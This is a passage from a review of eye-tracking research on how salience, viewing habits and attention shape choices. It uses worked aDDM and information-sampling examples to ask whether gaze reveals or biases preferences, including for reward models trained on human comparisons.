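5. Add up the maps within each channel, normalise the three totals in the same way, and average them.
6. Move the focus of attention to the highest point, a rule known as winner-take-all. Then suppress that location for a while so that the next-highest point can win. This suppression is called inhibition of return.

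Normalisation strongly affects the outcome. For example, a shelf might hold chocolate in a red wrapper, nuts in a plain bag and crackers in a plain box. For simplicity, assume each channel has only one map, already rescaled to run from 0 to 10.

| Channel | Chocolate | Nuts | Crackers | Average of the lower peaks | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $(10-2)^2 = 64$ |
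| Intensity | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | $(10-8)^2 = 4$ |
| Orientation | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | $(10-9)^2 = 1$ |

After multiplication, the chocolate has values of 640, 32 and 9, which average 227. The nuts average 59 and the crackers 57. (With one map per channel, the second normalisation changes nothing.) Without the multipliers, the chocolate would have averaged 9, the nuts 7 and the crackers 6.7, so normalisation has turned the chocolate's modest lead into a roughly fourfold one. The colour channel dominates because only one packet is red, and if all three were equally red, the colour multiplier would be zero.

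The model therefore selects the chocolate first, then the nuts, then the crackers, whether or not the shopper likes chocolate. Itti and colleagues found that most of the locations it selected in real photographs were objects of interest, such as faces, flags and vehicles. However, they did not test it against recorded eye movements. A standard salience model predicted scanpaths poorly in Mathe and Sminchisescu's comparison, so a sceptic needs more than contrast to explain where people look.

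### Habits of the eye

Some of the rest comes from habits that have little to do with the picture. The best known is the centre bias, the tendency to look at the middle of an image more than at its edges. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* includes a test of how well this habit alone predicts fixations on MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs that 15 people viewed. A centre-bias map that was the same for every photograph ranked fixated locations above non-fixated ones 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and deep networks given the photograph as input reached 90% to 94%.

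This measure overstates how well the centre map predicts fixations, because it checks only the ranking of locations. When predictions are compared by probability, the content of the photograph matters a great deal. The best model gave the places people fixated about 4.5 times the probability that the centre map gave them.

The eyes also tend to keep moving in the same direction. D'Agostino, Schwetlick and colleagues (2025), in *What Moves the Eyes*, found this tendency especially after long saccades and later in a scanpath. It remained when they controlled for where the salient objects were. Early saccades tended to go left. People also make more horizontal saccades than vertical ones, partly because of the pictures themselves. *Horizontal saccade bias results from combination of saliency anisotropies and egocentric biases* reports that the layout of salient content predicts the strength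 of this bias better than two other image features do. A shopper who starts near the middle of a web page and looks along a row of products may simply be following these habits.

Readers skip many short, common words, such as "of" and "the", and often fixate long words more than once. They also look longer at a rare word than at a common one of the same length. At the end of a line of English, the eyes make a long jump back to the left, which often falls short and needs a small correction, so narrow columns produce extra fixations near the start of each line. Someone comparing two chatbot answers will tend to look longer at the one with longer and rarer words, even if she prefers the other.

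### SceneWalk and its inputs

The SceneWalk model combines several of these habits to predict whole scanpaths. It is mechanistic, meaning that each part of the calculation stands for a process in the viewer. *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models* (2016) describes how it works. The model multiplies a map of the picture by a bell-shaped window around the current fixation, because people take in less detail further away. A second map builds up more slowly around places the viewer has already fixated. SceneWalk subtracts this map from the first, and the result determines the probability of each possible next fixation. *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016) added a starting map with more attention near the centre.

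D'Agostino and colleagues improved SceneWalk by looking for fixations that a deep network, DeepGaze III, predicted much better. These fixations led them to add three mechanisms. The first makes the eyes tend to continue in the same direction or return, depending on the length of the last saccade. The second favours horizontal and leftward movement. The third concentrates early fixations on the most salient places and lets later ones spread out. On MIT1003, the additions raised the variance SceneWalk explained from 35% to 70%. According to *What Moves the Eyes*, they closed more than 56% of the gap between SceneWalk and deep networks.

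SceneWalk's map of a picture is normally a fixation density, a record of where people looked in that picture. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, explain that researchers use such records to avoid the errors of an imperfect salience model, and that D'Agostino and colleagues mixed a salience model's output into theirs. The input therefore already reflects whatever drew other viewers to each spot, including its meaning and any goals they shared, so SceneWalk does not show that mechanics and contrast explain 70% of gaze. It does show that other people's fixations and a few habits can predict much of a scanpath without any information about the viewer's tastes.

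The picture's influence on gaze also fades quickly. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* compares two versions of its model. The first uses only where people tend to look in a photograph, while the second also uses the viewer's previous fixations in order. The first version's predictions scored about 2.7 bits at the start of viewing but only 0.25 bits by the twelfth fixation, where each bit means a doubling of the probability given to the right place. The second version stayed about equally accurate throughout. Late fixations therefore depend heavily on where the viewer has already looked. This could reflect something personal, but viewers would produce the same pattern by avoiding places they had already seen and covering the scene systematically.

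### Brighter snacks

If salience affected only where people look, researchers could correct for it by comparing gaze with choices. In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (2012), Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues tested whether salience also affects the choices.

In the first experiment, seven people who had not eaten for three hours ranked 15 snacks from most to least favourite. Each then made 1,050 choices between two snacks, knowing that they would eat one of their choices at the end. Each of the two snacks appeared among eight other items, as on a crowded shelf. The researchers left one of the two at full brightness and dimmed everything else on the screen to 65%. After 70 to 500 milliseconds, a pattern covered the display, and the participant chose by looking towards the side where the preferred snack had been.

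At exposures shorter than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced choices more than the participants' own rankings did. The rankings had more influence at longer exposures, but brightness still had a significant effect at 500 milliseconds. The effect of being brighter was more than twice that of being one place higher in the ranking at the shortest exposure, but smaller than that of one place at the longest.

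The effect depended on how strongly participants preferred one snack to the other. When two snacks were at least seven places apart in a participant's ranking, participants chose the one they preferred more than 70% of the time at exposures of 300 milliseconds or longer, even if the other was brighter. When the snacks were ranked closer together, they chose the brighter but less-liked one at least 40% of the time.

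Half a second is a short time to choose a snack, so the next experiment allowed up to 1.5 seconds. Five people had to keep a running count in their heads while choosing. Preference clearly outweighed brightness only at 1.5 seconds, and brightness still affected choices then. In these earlier experiments, a reflexive glance at the bright snack would have counted as a choice, so in a third experiment the same five people pressed keys instead of moving their eyes. Preference then became the stronger influence at one second.

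The groups of seven and five people were very small, although each person made a great many choices. Milosavljevic and colleagues also did not record sequences of fixations, so they did not show that people chose the brighter snack because they looked at it more. *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* reports a smaller effect among 50 people online. They chose the healthier of two foods 53% of the time when it was more salient, 50% when neither stood out, and 47% when the unhealthy food did, a shift of six percentage points. Taste shifted choices by 42 points, from 29% when the healthier food was not the tastier one to 71% when it was.

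Salience may also affect how people compare items, and not just the final movement. In *The effect of visual salience on memory-based choices*, people had to pick the item that matched one they had seen before in one version of the task, and the item that did not match in another. They picked the salient item more often in the first version and less often in the second. If salient items simply attracted the response, people would have picked them more often in both.

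### Why choices do not correct the error

Checking gaze against choices can therefore seem to confirm a preference that does not exist. Suppose a shopper likes two snacks equally. Because one has a brighter wrapper, she looks at it longer on 70% of her visits and buys it on 60%, but where she looks on a given visit is independent of what she buys. She then buys the snack she looked at longer on $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$ of visits. An observer with data from enough visits would find that gaze predicts her purchases better than chance, and might conclude that her gaze reveals what she likes.

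Milosavljevic and colleagues could separate the effects of preference and brightness because they had ranked preferences beforehand and controlled the brightness. Randomly swapping the wrappers would also separate these effects for the shopper. An observer of ordinary shopping has neither prior rankings nor control over the packaging. A reward model trained on the shopper's purchases would learn to assign reward to bright packaging, and adding her gaze would strengthen the error because brightness biases both in the same direction.

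### Does meaning matter more than contrast?

The main reply to the sceptics is that people look at what is meaningful, which often also has high contrast. To test this, the psychologists John Henderson and Taylor Hayes cut photographs of scenes into small overlapping patches, asked people to rate how meaningful each patch was on its own, and combined the ratings into a meaning map. They could then compare it with a salience map of the same scene.

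In the first study that *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* reviews, people looked at each scene for 12 seconds to prepare for questions about their memory of it or its beauty. Maps of the scene's meaning and maps of its visual salience both predicted where they looked. But the two kinds of map overlap, and once the researchers controlled for this statistically, only meaning still helped explain where people looked.

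*Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description* found that meaning's advantage over salience was largest at the first fixation, the reverse of what we would expect if salience attracted the first few looks before meaning took over. Meaning explained 35.2% of the variance in first fixations, 20.4% in second ones and 16.3% in third ones, while salience explained 11.0%, 12.5% and 10.3%. Centre bias could also explain meaning's advantage, since meaningful things are often in the middle of a photograph. *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience* tested this by comparing the maps for each of 20 scenes with fixations on the same scene and on the other 19. A map that captured only a general bias towards the centre would fit the fixations on all 20 scenes about equally well.

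These studies compared meaning with low-level contrast, though, and modern "salience" models use much more than contrast. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016), in *DeepGaze II*, predicted fixations from the internal features of a network trained to recognise objects. Their model captured about 87% of the information that they estimated any model could capture about where people look, compared with 56% for its predecessor. They based that limit on how well some viewers' fixations predict another's. Agrawal and colleagues have since raised the estimate, typically by 5% to 15% per image, using a better method. *Vision toolkit part 3* notes that researchers also use "saliency map" for several different things, including a plain heat map of fixations. Part of the disagreement is therefore about terms, since one paper may count a network that has learned to find objects as a salience model while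 another treats it as evidence for meaning.

Meaning maps are also limited because their raters see each patch alone, so the ratings can miss meaning that depends on how objects relate to each other. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* used pairs of images in which a small visual change altered what was going on in the scene. The change shifted fixations most when people had to describe the scene, less when they viewed it freely, and least when they searched for an object or counted objects. This pattern is hard to explain by visual contrast, and it suggests that people with no assigned task are often trying to understand what they see.

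### Shared meaning and personal preference

The reply rebuts the claim that contrast alone determines where people look. Earlier evidence from COCO-Search18 supports it, since people searching similar scenes looked at different parts depending on their target. But the reply doesn't help much with inferring preferences. The people who rated the patches were strangers to the people whose fixations the maps predicted. If strangers' ratings can predict a fixation, that fixation mostly reflects what people in general find informative.

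People also don't always want what they find informative. Most people would look at a snake on a path, a car crash or a warning label, and an algorithm that treated looking as a sign of value would wrongly infer that they value all three. Even a shared liking, such as a general fondness for chocolate, cannot explain why one shopper buys chocolate and another buys nuts.

Personal preference has to appear as a difference between one viewer's gaze and other people's on the same scene. These differences are small on average, since including the viewer's identity improved the predictions of *DeepGaze3.5-VL* by only about 5%. That improvement reflects every way in which people's viewing differs, from a habit of starting on the left to an interest in faces, and only some of these relate to what a person wants.

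## The view that looking is part of liking

On both views described so far, a shopper already has her preferences when she starts looking. Some psychologists think that she often forms them while looking, and that looking longer at something makes her more likely to choose it.

### The gaze cascade

The best-known evidence comes from Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*. They showed people two faces side by side and asked them to choose the more attractive one, with no time limit. In the main version of the task, an earlier group of viewers had given the two faces almost the same average rating. The researchers lined up the eye-tracking recordings at the key press and worked backwards to calculate how often people were looking at the face they went on to choose.

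At first, people divided their gaze about equally, but in the last second or so it drifted towards the face they were about to choose, until they were looking at it up to 83% of the time. Shimojo and colleagues named this drift the gaze cascade. It was weaker when one face was clearly more attractive, and weaker still when people had to pick the rounder or the less attractive face. It was strongest for abstract shapes participants had never seen before. When nine people judged the same pairs of faces on two successive days, they changed their minds in 23% of cases, and the cascade appeared in those cases too. Most of these tasks had only five participants each, so the differences between tasks are less certain than the cascade itself.

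Shimojo and colleagues explained the cascade by combining two older findings. People look longer at things they prefer (preferential looking), and they come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect). Together these could form a loop in which looking slightly more at one face makes a person like it slightly more, which makes her look at it even more, until her preference is strong enough for her to make a conscious choice.

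In this model, gaze adds to a separate and more stable judgement, such as how well each face matches the person's idea of an attractive one. When that judgement is unclear, gaze should contribute more. This would explain why the cascade was strongest for unfamiliar shapes and closely matched faces.

### Moving people's eyes

The cascade alone doesn't show that gaze affects preference, since people might look at the face they have come to like. Shimojo and colleagues therefore controlled where people looked. Each participant first rated the faces, and the computer paired those with the closest ratings. One face then appeared for 900 milliseconds on one side of the screen, followed by the other for 300 milliseconds on the opposite side, and the two alternated this way for several rounds. Participants followed the faces with their eyes and then chose the more attractive one.

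| What participants did | Rounds | Chose the face shown longer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the faces from side to side | 2 | 51.2% |
| Followed the faces from side to side | 6 | 59.0% |
| Followed the faces from side to side | 12 | 59.2% |
| Followed the faces up and down | 6 | 60.2% |
| Watched both faces appear in the centre | 6 | 45.8% |
| Looked at the centre while the faces appeared at the sides | 6 | 49.8% |
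| Followed the faces and chose the rounder one | 6 | 51.8% |

Only the three results close to 60% differed significantly from chance. The groups had only 10 to 15 people each, but the two that kept their eyes still showed no sign of favouring the face shown longer. Shimojo and colleagues therefore concluded that moving the eyes to a face matters, and not just seeing it.

### The attentional drift-diffusion model

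The idea of a loop doesn't predict how much a given amount of looking will change a choice. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) developed a model that does in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. They asked 39 students who had not eaten for three hours to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the experiment. Each student then made 100 choices between two snacks they had not rated negatively, with no time limit, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Afterwards, each student ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

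The attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM) builds on a standard model of quick decisions. In the standard model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and keeps a running total of how much it favours one over the other. The total drifts up or down until it reaches one of two bounds, and the person then chooses the corresponding option. In the aDDM, the total $V$ starts at 0. The person takes the left snack if it reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. The change in $V$ during each millisecond depends on where the person is looking:

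$$\text{looking left:}\quad V_t = V_{t-1} + d\,(r_{\text{left}} - \theta\, r_{\text{right}}) + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\text{looking right:}\quad V_t = V_{t-1} + d\,(\theta\, r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_{\text{left}}$ and $r_{\text{right}}$ are the person's ratings of the two snacks, $d$ sets the speed, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model adds $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the rating of the snack the person isn't looking at. If $\theta$ is 1, gaze makes no difference and the model reduces to the standard one. If $\theta$ is 0, the person ignores the snack she isn't looking at.

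Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to the even-numbered trials and obtained $d = 0.0002$ per millisecond, $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\theta = 0.3$. A snack therefore counted for 30% of its value while the person was looking at the other one. Fixing $\theta$ at either 0 or 1 made the fit significantly worse. When they fitted the model to each student separately, the average $\theta$ was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 35 of the 39 students had a value below 1.

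They then compared the model's predictions with the odd-numbered trials. The model matched the students' choices well, including how often they picked the higher-rated snack, which was only 78% of the time. It also predicted that people would tend to choose the snack they looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other, and that a longer first look at a snack would make them more likely to choose it. The recordings showed both patterns. Students looked at the left snack first 74% of the time, and those who did so most often also tended to choose it more often.

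The aDDM includes only half of the loop that Shimojo and colleagues proposed. In the model, looking affects the running total, but the total doesn't affect where the person looks next. This was a reasonable simplification for these recordings, because the first look was no more likely to go to the better snack, and later looks at well-liked snacks were not significantly longer.

Even so, a model of this kind can produce a gaze cascade. Evidence for an option builds up faster while the person is looking at it, so people usually choose an option after a run of looks at it. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* (Stewart, Hermens and Matthews, 2015) cites simulations in which the eyes moved at random, with no feedback from preference to gaze, and researchers still found a cascade when they worked backwards from the decision. The cascade is therefore weak evidence for a full loop, and the stronger evidence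 that looking affects choice comes from experiments that control gaze.

### A choice between a 6 and a 5

Suppose a shopper rates the left snack 6 and the right snack 5, and $\theta$ is 0.3. While she looks left, $V$ drifts upwards at a rate proportional to $6 - 0.3 \times 5 = 4.5$. While she looks right, the rate is proportional to $0.3 \times 6 - 5 = -3.2$, so $V$ drifts towards the snack she likes less. Without noise, she would choose the left snack after looking only at it for about 1.1 seconds, or the right snack after looking only at it for about 1.6 seconds.

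If she spends a share $p$ of her time looking left, the average drift is proportional to

$$4.5p - 3.2(1-p) = 7.7p - 3.2,$$

which is zero when $p = 3.2/7.7$, or about 42%. If she looks left for less than 42% of the time, $V$ tends to drift towards the snack she likes less.

This makes the worse choice more likely but, because of the noise, not certain. If her eyes switch so quickly that only the average drift matters, then with the fitted values of $d$ and $\sigma$, the probability of choosing the left snack is $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the average drift in rating points.

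| Share of time looking left | Average drift, $x$ | Probability of choosing the left snack |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.89 | 29% |
| 41.6% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 66% |
| 60% | 1.42 | 81% |
| 70% | 2.19 | 90% |

The ratings are the same in every row, but the probability of choosing the better snack rises from 29% to 90%. Rearranging the drift separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of gaze:

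$$x = \frac{1+\theta}{2}\,(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}) + (1-\theta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(r_{\text{left}} + r_{\text{right}})$$

The term with the difference in ratings represents her preference. The term with their sum is the bias due to gaze. This bias is zero when she looks at both snacks equally, and it grows with how much she likes the pair. If she dislikes both snacks, the sum is negative and the bias reverses, so looking longer at a snack makes her less likely to choose it.

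### Longer looks at good and bad food

Armel, Beaumel and Rangel tested this prediction in experiments published in 2008, using a method like that of Shimojo and colleagues. Two items that a participant had rated about equally appeared alternately, six times each, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. They measured how much more often participants chose the left item when it was shown longer.

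In the first experiment, 60 hungry people chose between junk foods that they liked. Showing an item for longer raised the probability of choosing it by 7.3 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The second experiment, with 105 people, included foods that many participants disliked, such as Spam and baby food, and the researchers strongly encouraged participants to eat at least three spoonfuls of one food they chose. Showing a food for longer raised the probability of choosing it by 11.2 points if the participant liked it or felt neutral about it, but lowered the probability by 7 points if the participant disliked it. In the third experiment, 98 people chose art posters to take home, and the effect was 9.7 points. The equivalent effect for faces in the study by Shimojo and colleagues was about 18 points, since people chose the face shown longer 59% of the time and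 the other 41%.

The reversal is hard to explain by mere exposure, which should make people like anything more, but it follows directly from the aDDM. If both foods have a rating of −5, looking left gives a drift proportional to $-5 + 0.3 \times 5 = -3.5$, away from the food on the left. But the effect was also strong for neutral foods, where the ratings add up to roughly zero and the model predicts almost no bias. Armel and colleagues suggested that the model's formula for the drift may be wrong.

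### Letting people look freely

In those experiments, people saw one item at a time and at a fixed pace. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, used a method closer to ordinary looking. Participants saw two tilted lines and chose the one closer in angle to a target they had memorized. The correct answer did not depend on taste, but the aDDM fitted these choices reasonably well too, with $\theta = 0.36$.

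In their second experiment, 20 people could look back and forth between the lines. The computer had secretly selected one line, which appeared slightly earlier to attract the first look. As soon as a person had looked at that line for a total of 800 milliseconds and at the other for 200, both lines disappeared and the person had to choose. None of the participants reported noticing that their gaze controlled the timing.

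When the two lines were equally close to the target angle, people were 14 percentage points more likely to choose the left line if it was the selected one. The researchers had expected an effect of about this size from the first experiment, in which they had not controlled gaze. They suggest that earlier studies found smaller effects because those studies' methods shifted attention less successfully. But the 14-point figure comes only from trials in which the person did look longer at the selected line, about three-quarters of the trials the researchers kept. Discarding the rest makes the comparison less random, because people may have looked longer at a line they already favoured.

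Other experiments have found weaker effects or none. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews cite a study of art photographs in which a similar technique produced a bias of about 5%, and another by the same researchers in which exposure had no effect. In *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, Morii and Sakagami (2015) tested whether the last look affects choice. Eight people compared pairs of meaningless figures. Once they had looked at both, the figures disappeared as soon as their gaze returned to the one the researchers had selected in advance. They chose that figure 49.1% of the time, no better than chance.

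In a second experiment, the figures disappeared when another eight participants looked back at either one. This time, participants chose the figure they had just looked at in 57.5% of trials. The last look therefore predicted the choice when participants controlled it, but had no effect when the researchers selected it. Morii and Sakagami suggest that many participants had already decided by the time the figures disappeared. When the same pair appeared twice, people made the same choice about four times out of five.

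Researchers still dispute whether attention changes choices in general. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, pooled 18 published and unpublished articles because the question remained open after years of research. The 2022 journal version still describes the evidence as "mixed and highly contended". The positive results mostly involve options that a person finds about equally good, so they suggest that gaze can tip a close choice, not that it can make people choose something they clearly like less.

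### What gaze adds to a record of choices

If looking is part of choosing, dwell time should contain information about the choice that ratings do not. Vaidya and Fellows (2015) tested this in *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*. Sixty people, 33 of whom had frontal lobe damage, rated artworks and then chose between pairs. The researchers used rating and salience to predict how much longer each person would look at one artwork than the other, then subtracted this prediction from the actual difference in looking time.

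The looking time that remained still predicted choices. Each step up in this measure multiplied the odds of choosing an artwork by 1.47, compared with 2.79 for each extra point in its rating. In people with damage to the dorsomedial frontal lobe (the upper part near the midline), gaze influenced choices more and the difference in ratings influenced them less. An intact dorsomedial region may therefore help to limit the influence of gaze.

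Stewart, Hermens and Matthews found a similar pattern in choices between gambles. People tended to choose the gamble they looked at more often, largely independently of the probabilities and amounts of money. In the first experiment by Tavares and colleagues, the standard model predicted 68.4% of choices from the angles of the lines alone. The aDDM predicted 72.3% when it also used the difference in how long the person had looked at each line.

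Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, studied the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Thirty people each judged 60 pairs of AI-generated images, choosing the better response to a written prompt. A gaze cascade began about a second before the decision, and at the end people were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, and other gaze features without it reached 68%. On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13 seconds, a split of 52% to 48%, so dwell time only weakly indicates a single choice.

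Developers who collect comparisons already know which image the person chose, so they don't need gaze to predict it, but they usually don't know how sure the person was. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when they had low confidence and 0.31 times when they had high confidence. The number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. A developer could use the number of switches to give less weight to choices that were close to guesses.

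### Correcting choices for gaze

If gaze biases choices, a gaze recording could also help remove the bias. Suppose a bright wrapper on the right draws the gaze of our shopper with ratings of 6 and 5, so that she looks left only 30% of the time. According to the aDDM, she will choose the left snack on about 29% of her visits. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on those choices would score the right snack 0.89 higher than the left, although she prefers the left one.

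An observer who knew how she divided her gaze could subtract the bias. With $\theta = 0.3$ and ratings that add up to 11, the gaze term is $0.7 \times (0.3 - 0.5) \times 11 = -1.54$. Subtracting it from −0.89 leaves 0.65, and dividing by $(1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65$ gives 1, the true difference between her ratings.

If gaze simply reveals what people like, a long look at the chosen snack is further evidence that the shopper liked it. But if looking helps to cause the choice, the long look partly explains why she chose the snack, so the choice is weaker evidence of liking. The same recording could therefore raise or lower the estimated reward, depending on which view is right.

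The correction also needs information that comparisons don't normally provide. A Bradley–Terry model determines only the difference between two scores, so scores of 6 and 5 are equivalent to scores of 1 and 0. The gaze term depends on their sum, which would be 11 in the first case and 1 in the second. An observer would need ratings on a scale with a meaningful zero, or would have to estimate the sum from many choices in which the shopper's gaze varied.

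The observer also needs the right value of $\theta$, which varied widely among the students in the snack experiment. Suppose gaze had no effect on the shopper's choices, so her true $\theta$ was 1, but the observer assumed 0.3. Her choices would already reflect the correct difference of 1, and the correction would change it to $(1 + 1.54)/0.65$, or about 3.9, nearly four times the true difference.

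Total looking times may not be enough either. The calculation above assumes that only the average drift matters, but a person may look at each snack only a few times before choosing. A common shortcut replaces the sequence of looks with the share of time spent on each option. In *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models*, Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) proved that this shortcut can lead to wrong estimates however much data a researcher collects.

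In their simplest example, the drift runs at a constant rate until a fixed time and then stops, and the shortcut always overestimates that rate in the long run. This happens because the average drift in a trial depends on when the person decides, which depends partly on the noise. In simulations of the aDDM, the shortcut also gave wrong estimates of the effect of attention. A reliable correction would therefore need the order and length of the looks, and Liu and colleagues have developed a faster way to calculate with the full sequence.

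The largest uncertainty is how much of the link between gaze and choice is causal. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledged that they could not determine this from their recordings. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) have since challenged the aDDM in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, a reanalysis which suggests that some of the looking comes after the decision. If a shopper looks longer at a snack because she has already decided to take it, the correction would remove part of the preference it was meant to recover.

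## The view that people look in order to find out

The aDDM describes how looks change a choice, but it doesn't explain why people look where they do. Some researchers think that people look at an option mainly to learn how much they would enjoy it. On this view, a long look at a snack may mean that the shopper likes it, that she doesn't know it well, or that she finds it hard to choose between it and another snack. An observer can tell these explanations apart only with a model of why she needed to look.

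### What one more look is worth

Suppose the shopper is considering three snacks. She has eaten the chocolate many times and expects 6 points of enjoyment from it, give or take 0.5. The nuts are a new brand, and she expects 5 points, give or take 2. She expects only 2 points from the crackers, also give or take 2. (Her beliefs follow a normal distribution, and the "give or take" is the standard deviation.) If she had to choose now, she would take the chocolate.

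Each look gives her a reading of a snack's worth, with an error of about 2 points. A reading of the nuts is as reliable as what she already believes about them, so her new estimate would be the average of the two. Before looking, she can work out how far the reading is likely to move her estimate. This typical movement, $s$, is the square root of the drop in variance. For the nuts, the variance would fall from 4 to 2, so $s = 1.41$. For the chocolate, it would fall only from 0.25 to 0.235, so $s = 0.12$.

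A look helps her only if it could change what she buys. The nuts would have to gain more than 1 point to overtake the chocolate, which has a probability of 24%. The chocolate would have to lose more than 1 point to fall behind the nuts, and one look is almost certain not to do that. If $g$ is the gap that a snack's estimate would have to cross, the average gain from a look is

$$\text{gain} = s\left[\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{g}{s}\right) - \tfrac{g}{s}\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{g}{s}\right)\right)\right],$$

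where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point.

| Snack | Estimate | Standard deviation | Gain from one look | Gain if every standard deviation were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 6 | 0.5 | under 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Nuts | 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Crackers | 2 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Her next look should go to the nuts, although she expects to like the chocolate more. Suppose a look takes time and effort worth 0.05 points, and the reading is 4. Her estimate for the nuts drops to 4.5, and another look at them would gain her only about 0.01 points, so she stops and buys the chocolate. She looked only at the nuts, so an observer who equated looking with liking would have ranked them first. If the reading had been 8, her estimate for the nuts would have risen to 6.5, half a point above the chocolate. Another look would then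 have been worth 0.13 points, so she would have looked at the nuts again before deciding.

In the last column, she knows all three snacks equally badly. Looks at the chocolate and the nuts are then worth the same, and looks at the crackers are worth almost nothing. An observer could use her looking time to distinguish the chocolate and the nuts from the crackers, but not to tell which of the two she preferred. If the shelf held only the chocolate and the nuts, the observer would learn very little about her preference from her looking time, because the gap in value between two snacks is the same whichever one she looks at.

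### To look again or to choose

Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, built a full model on this reasoning. It assumes that a person makes a choice as follows:

1. She starts with the same uncertain belief about every item. The belief has a mean $\mu$, her current estimate, and a precision $\lambda$, which is 1 divided by the variance.
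2. Every 100 milliseconds, she receives a noisy reading $x$ of the true value of the item she is looking at, and learns nothing about the others.
3. She updates her belief about that item by Bayes' rule. If the readings have standard deviation $\sigma_x$, then

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \frac{1}{\sigma_x^2}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lambda\mu + x/\sigma_x^2}{\lambda_{\text{new}}}.$$

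4. She pays a small cost for each reading and an extra cost whenever she moves her eyes to a different item.
5. She either takes another reading, from whichever item she likes, or stops and chooses the item with the highest estimate.

Her payoff is the true value of the item she chooses minus the total penalty for looking. This is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, with her beliefs as the states and looks as most of the actions. The reward functions that Yang and colleagues learned from visual search rewarded the looks themselves, but in this model people look because it may lead them to a better snack. Inferring the rewards behind someone's gaze therefore means inferring a reward for outcomes, namely how much she values each snack.

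Under the best policy, she calculates for each item how much one more reading, followed by the best possible later decisions, would improve her final choice on average, then subtracts the cost of that reading and any later ones. She looks at the item with the highest result, or stops if no result is positive. These results are hard to calculate because they depend on every later decision. With three items, a belief state has six continuous dimensions (three estimates and three precisions), which is too many for the usual exact methods.

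Callaway and colleagues approximated the answer with three quantities that are easier to calculate. The first is the gain from a single extra reading, as in the table above. The second is the gain from learning one item's exact value, which for the new brand of nuts would be 0.40. The third is the gain from learning the exact values of all the items. The true benefit of further looking always lies between the first quantity and the third, so they took a weighted average:

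$$\text{value of looking} \approx w_1 G_{\text{one reading}} + w_2 G_{\text{one item}} + w_3 G_{\text{all items}} - (\text{cost} + w_4)$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1, and $w_4$ stands for the cost of later readings. To find good weights, they simulated choices with 8,000 different settings, ran further simulations of the most promising ones, and kept the best 80. They kept 80 rather than one because many settings earned nearly the same payoff but produced different eye movements. On a simpler problem that they could solve exactly, the approximation earned at least 92% of the best possible reward. They also added some randomness because people don't direct their eyes perfectly.

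### Two snacks and three

Callaway and colleagues tested the model on the two-snack choices that Krajbich and colleagues had recorded and on a similar experiment with three snacks. They fitted one set of five parameters to the even-numbered trials of both experiments, then compared the model's predictions with the odd-numbered trials. Because both experiments used the same parameters, any difference the model predicted between choosing from two snacks and choosing from three came from the structure of the problem.

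The fitted readings were so noisy that a person needed about seven of them, or 0.7 seconds of looking, to double the precision of her starting belief. The penalty for looking was small. A full second subtracted about a tenth of a point on the scale of the two-snack ratings, and switching to the other snack subtracted as much as another quarter of a second of looking.

Several patterns in the recordings matched the model. Fixations became longer as a trial went on, except for the last one, which the choice cut short. In the model, this happens because each new reading of a snack changes the estimate less than the one before. The first reading moves the estimate about 13% of the way towards that reading, but after 20 readings a new one moves it less than 4%, so the estimate takes longer to change enough to matter. Fixations were also longer with two snacks than with three, since people divided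 their looks between fewer items.

People also tended to look next at the snack they had seen least. With two snacks, this is partly automatic because the eyes can only move to the other one. With three, the eyes can move to either of two others, and people more often chose the one they had seen less, which is better evidence that uncertainty attracts the eyes.

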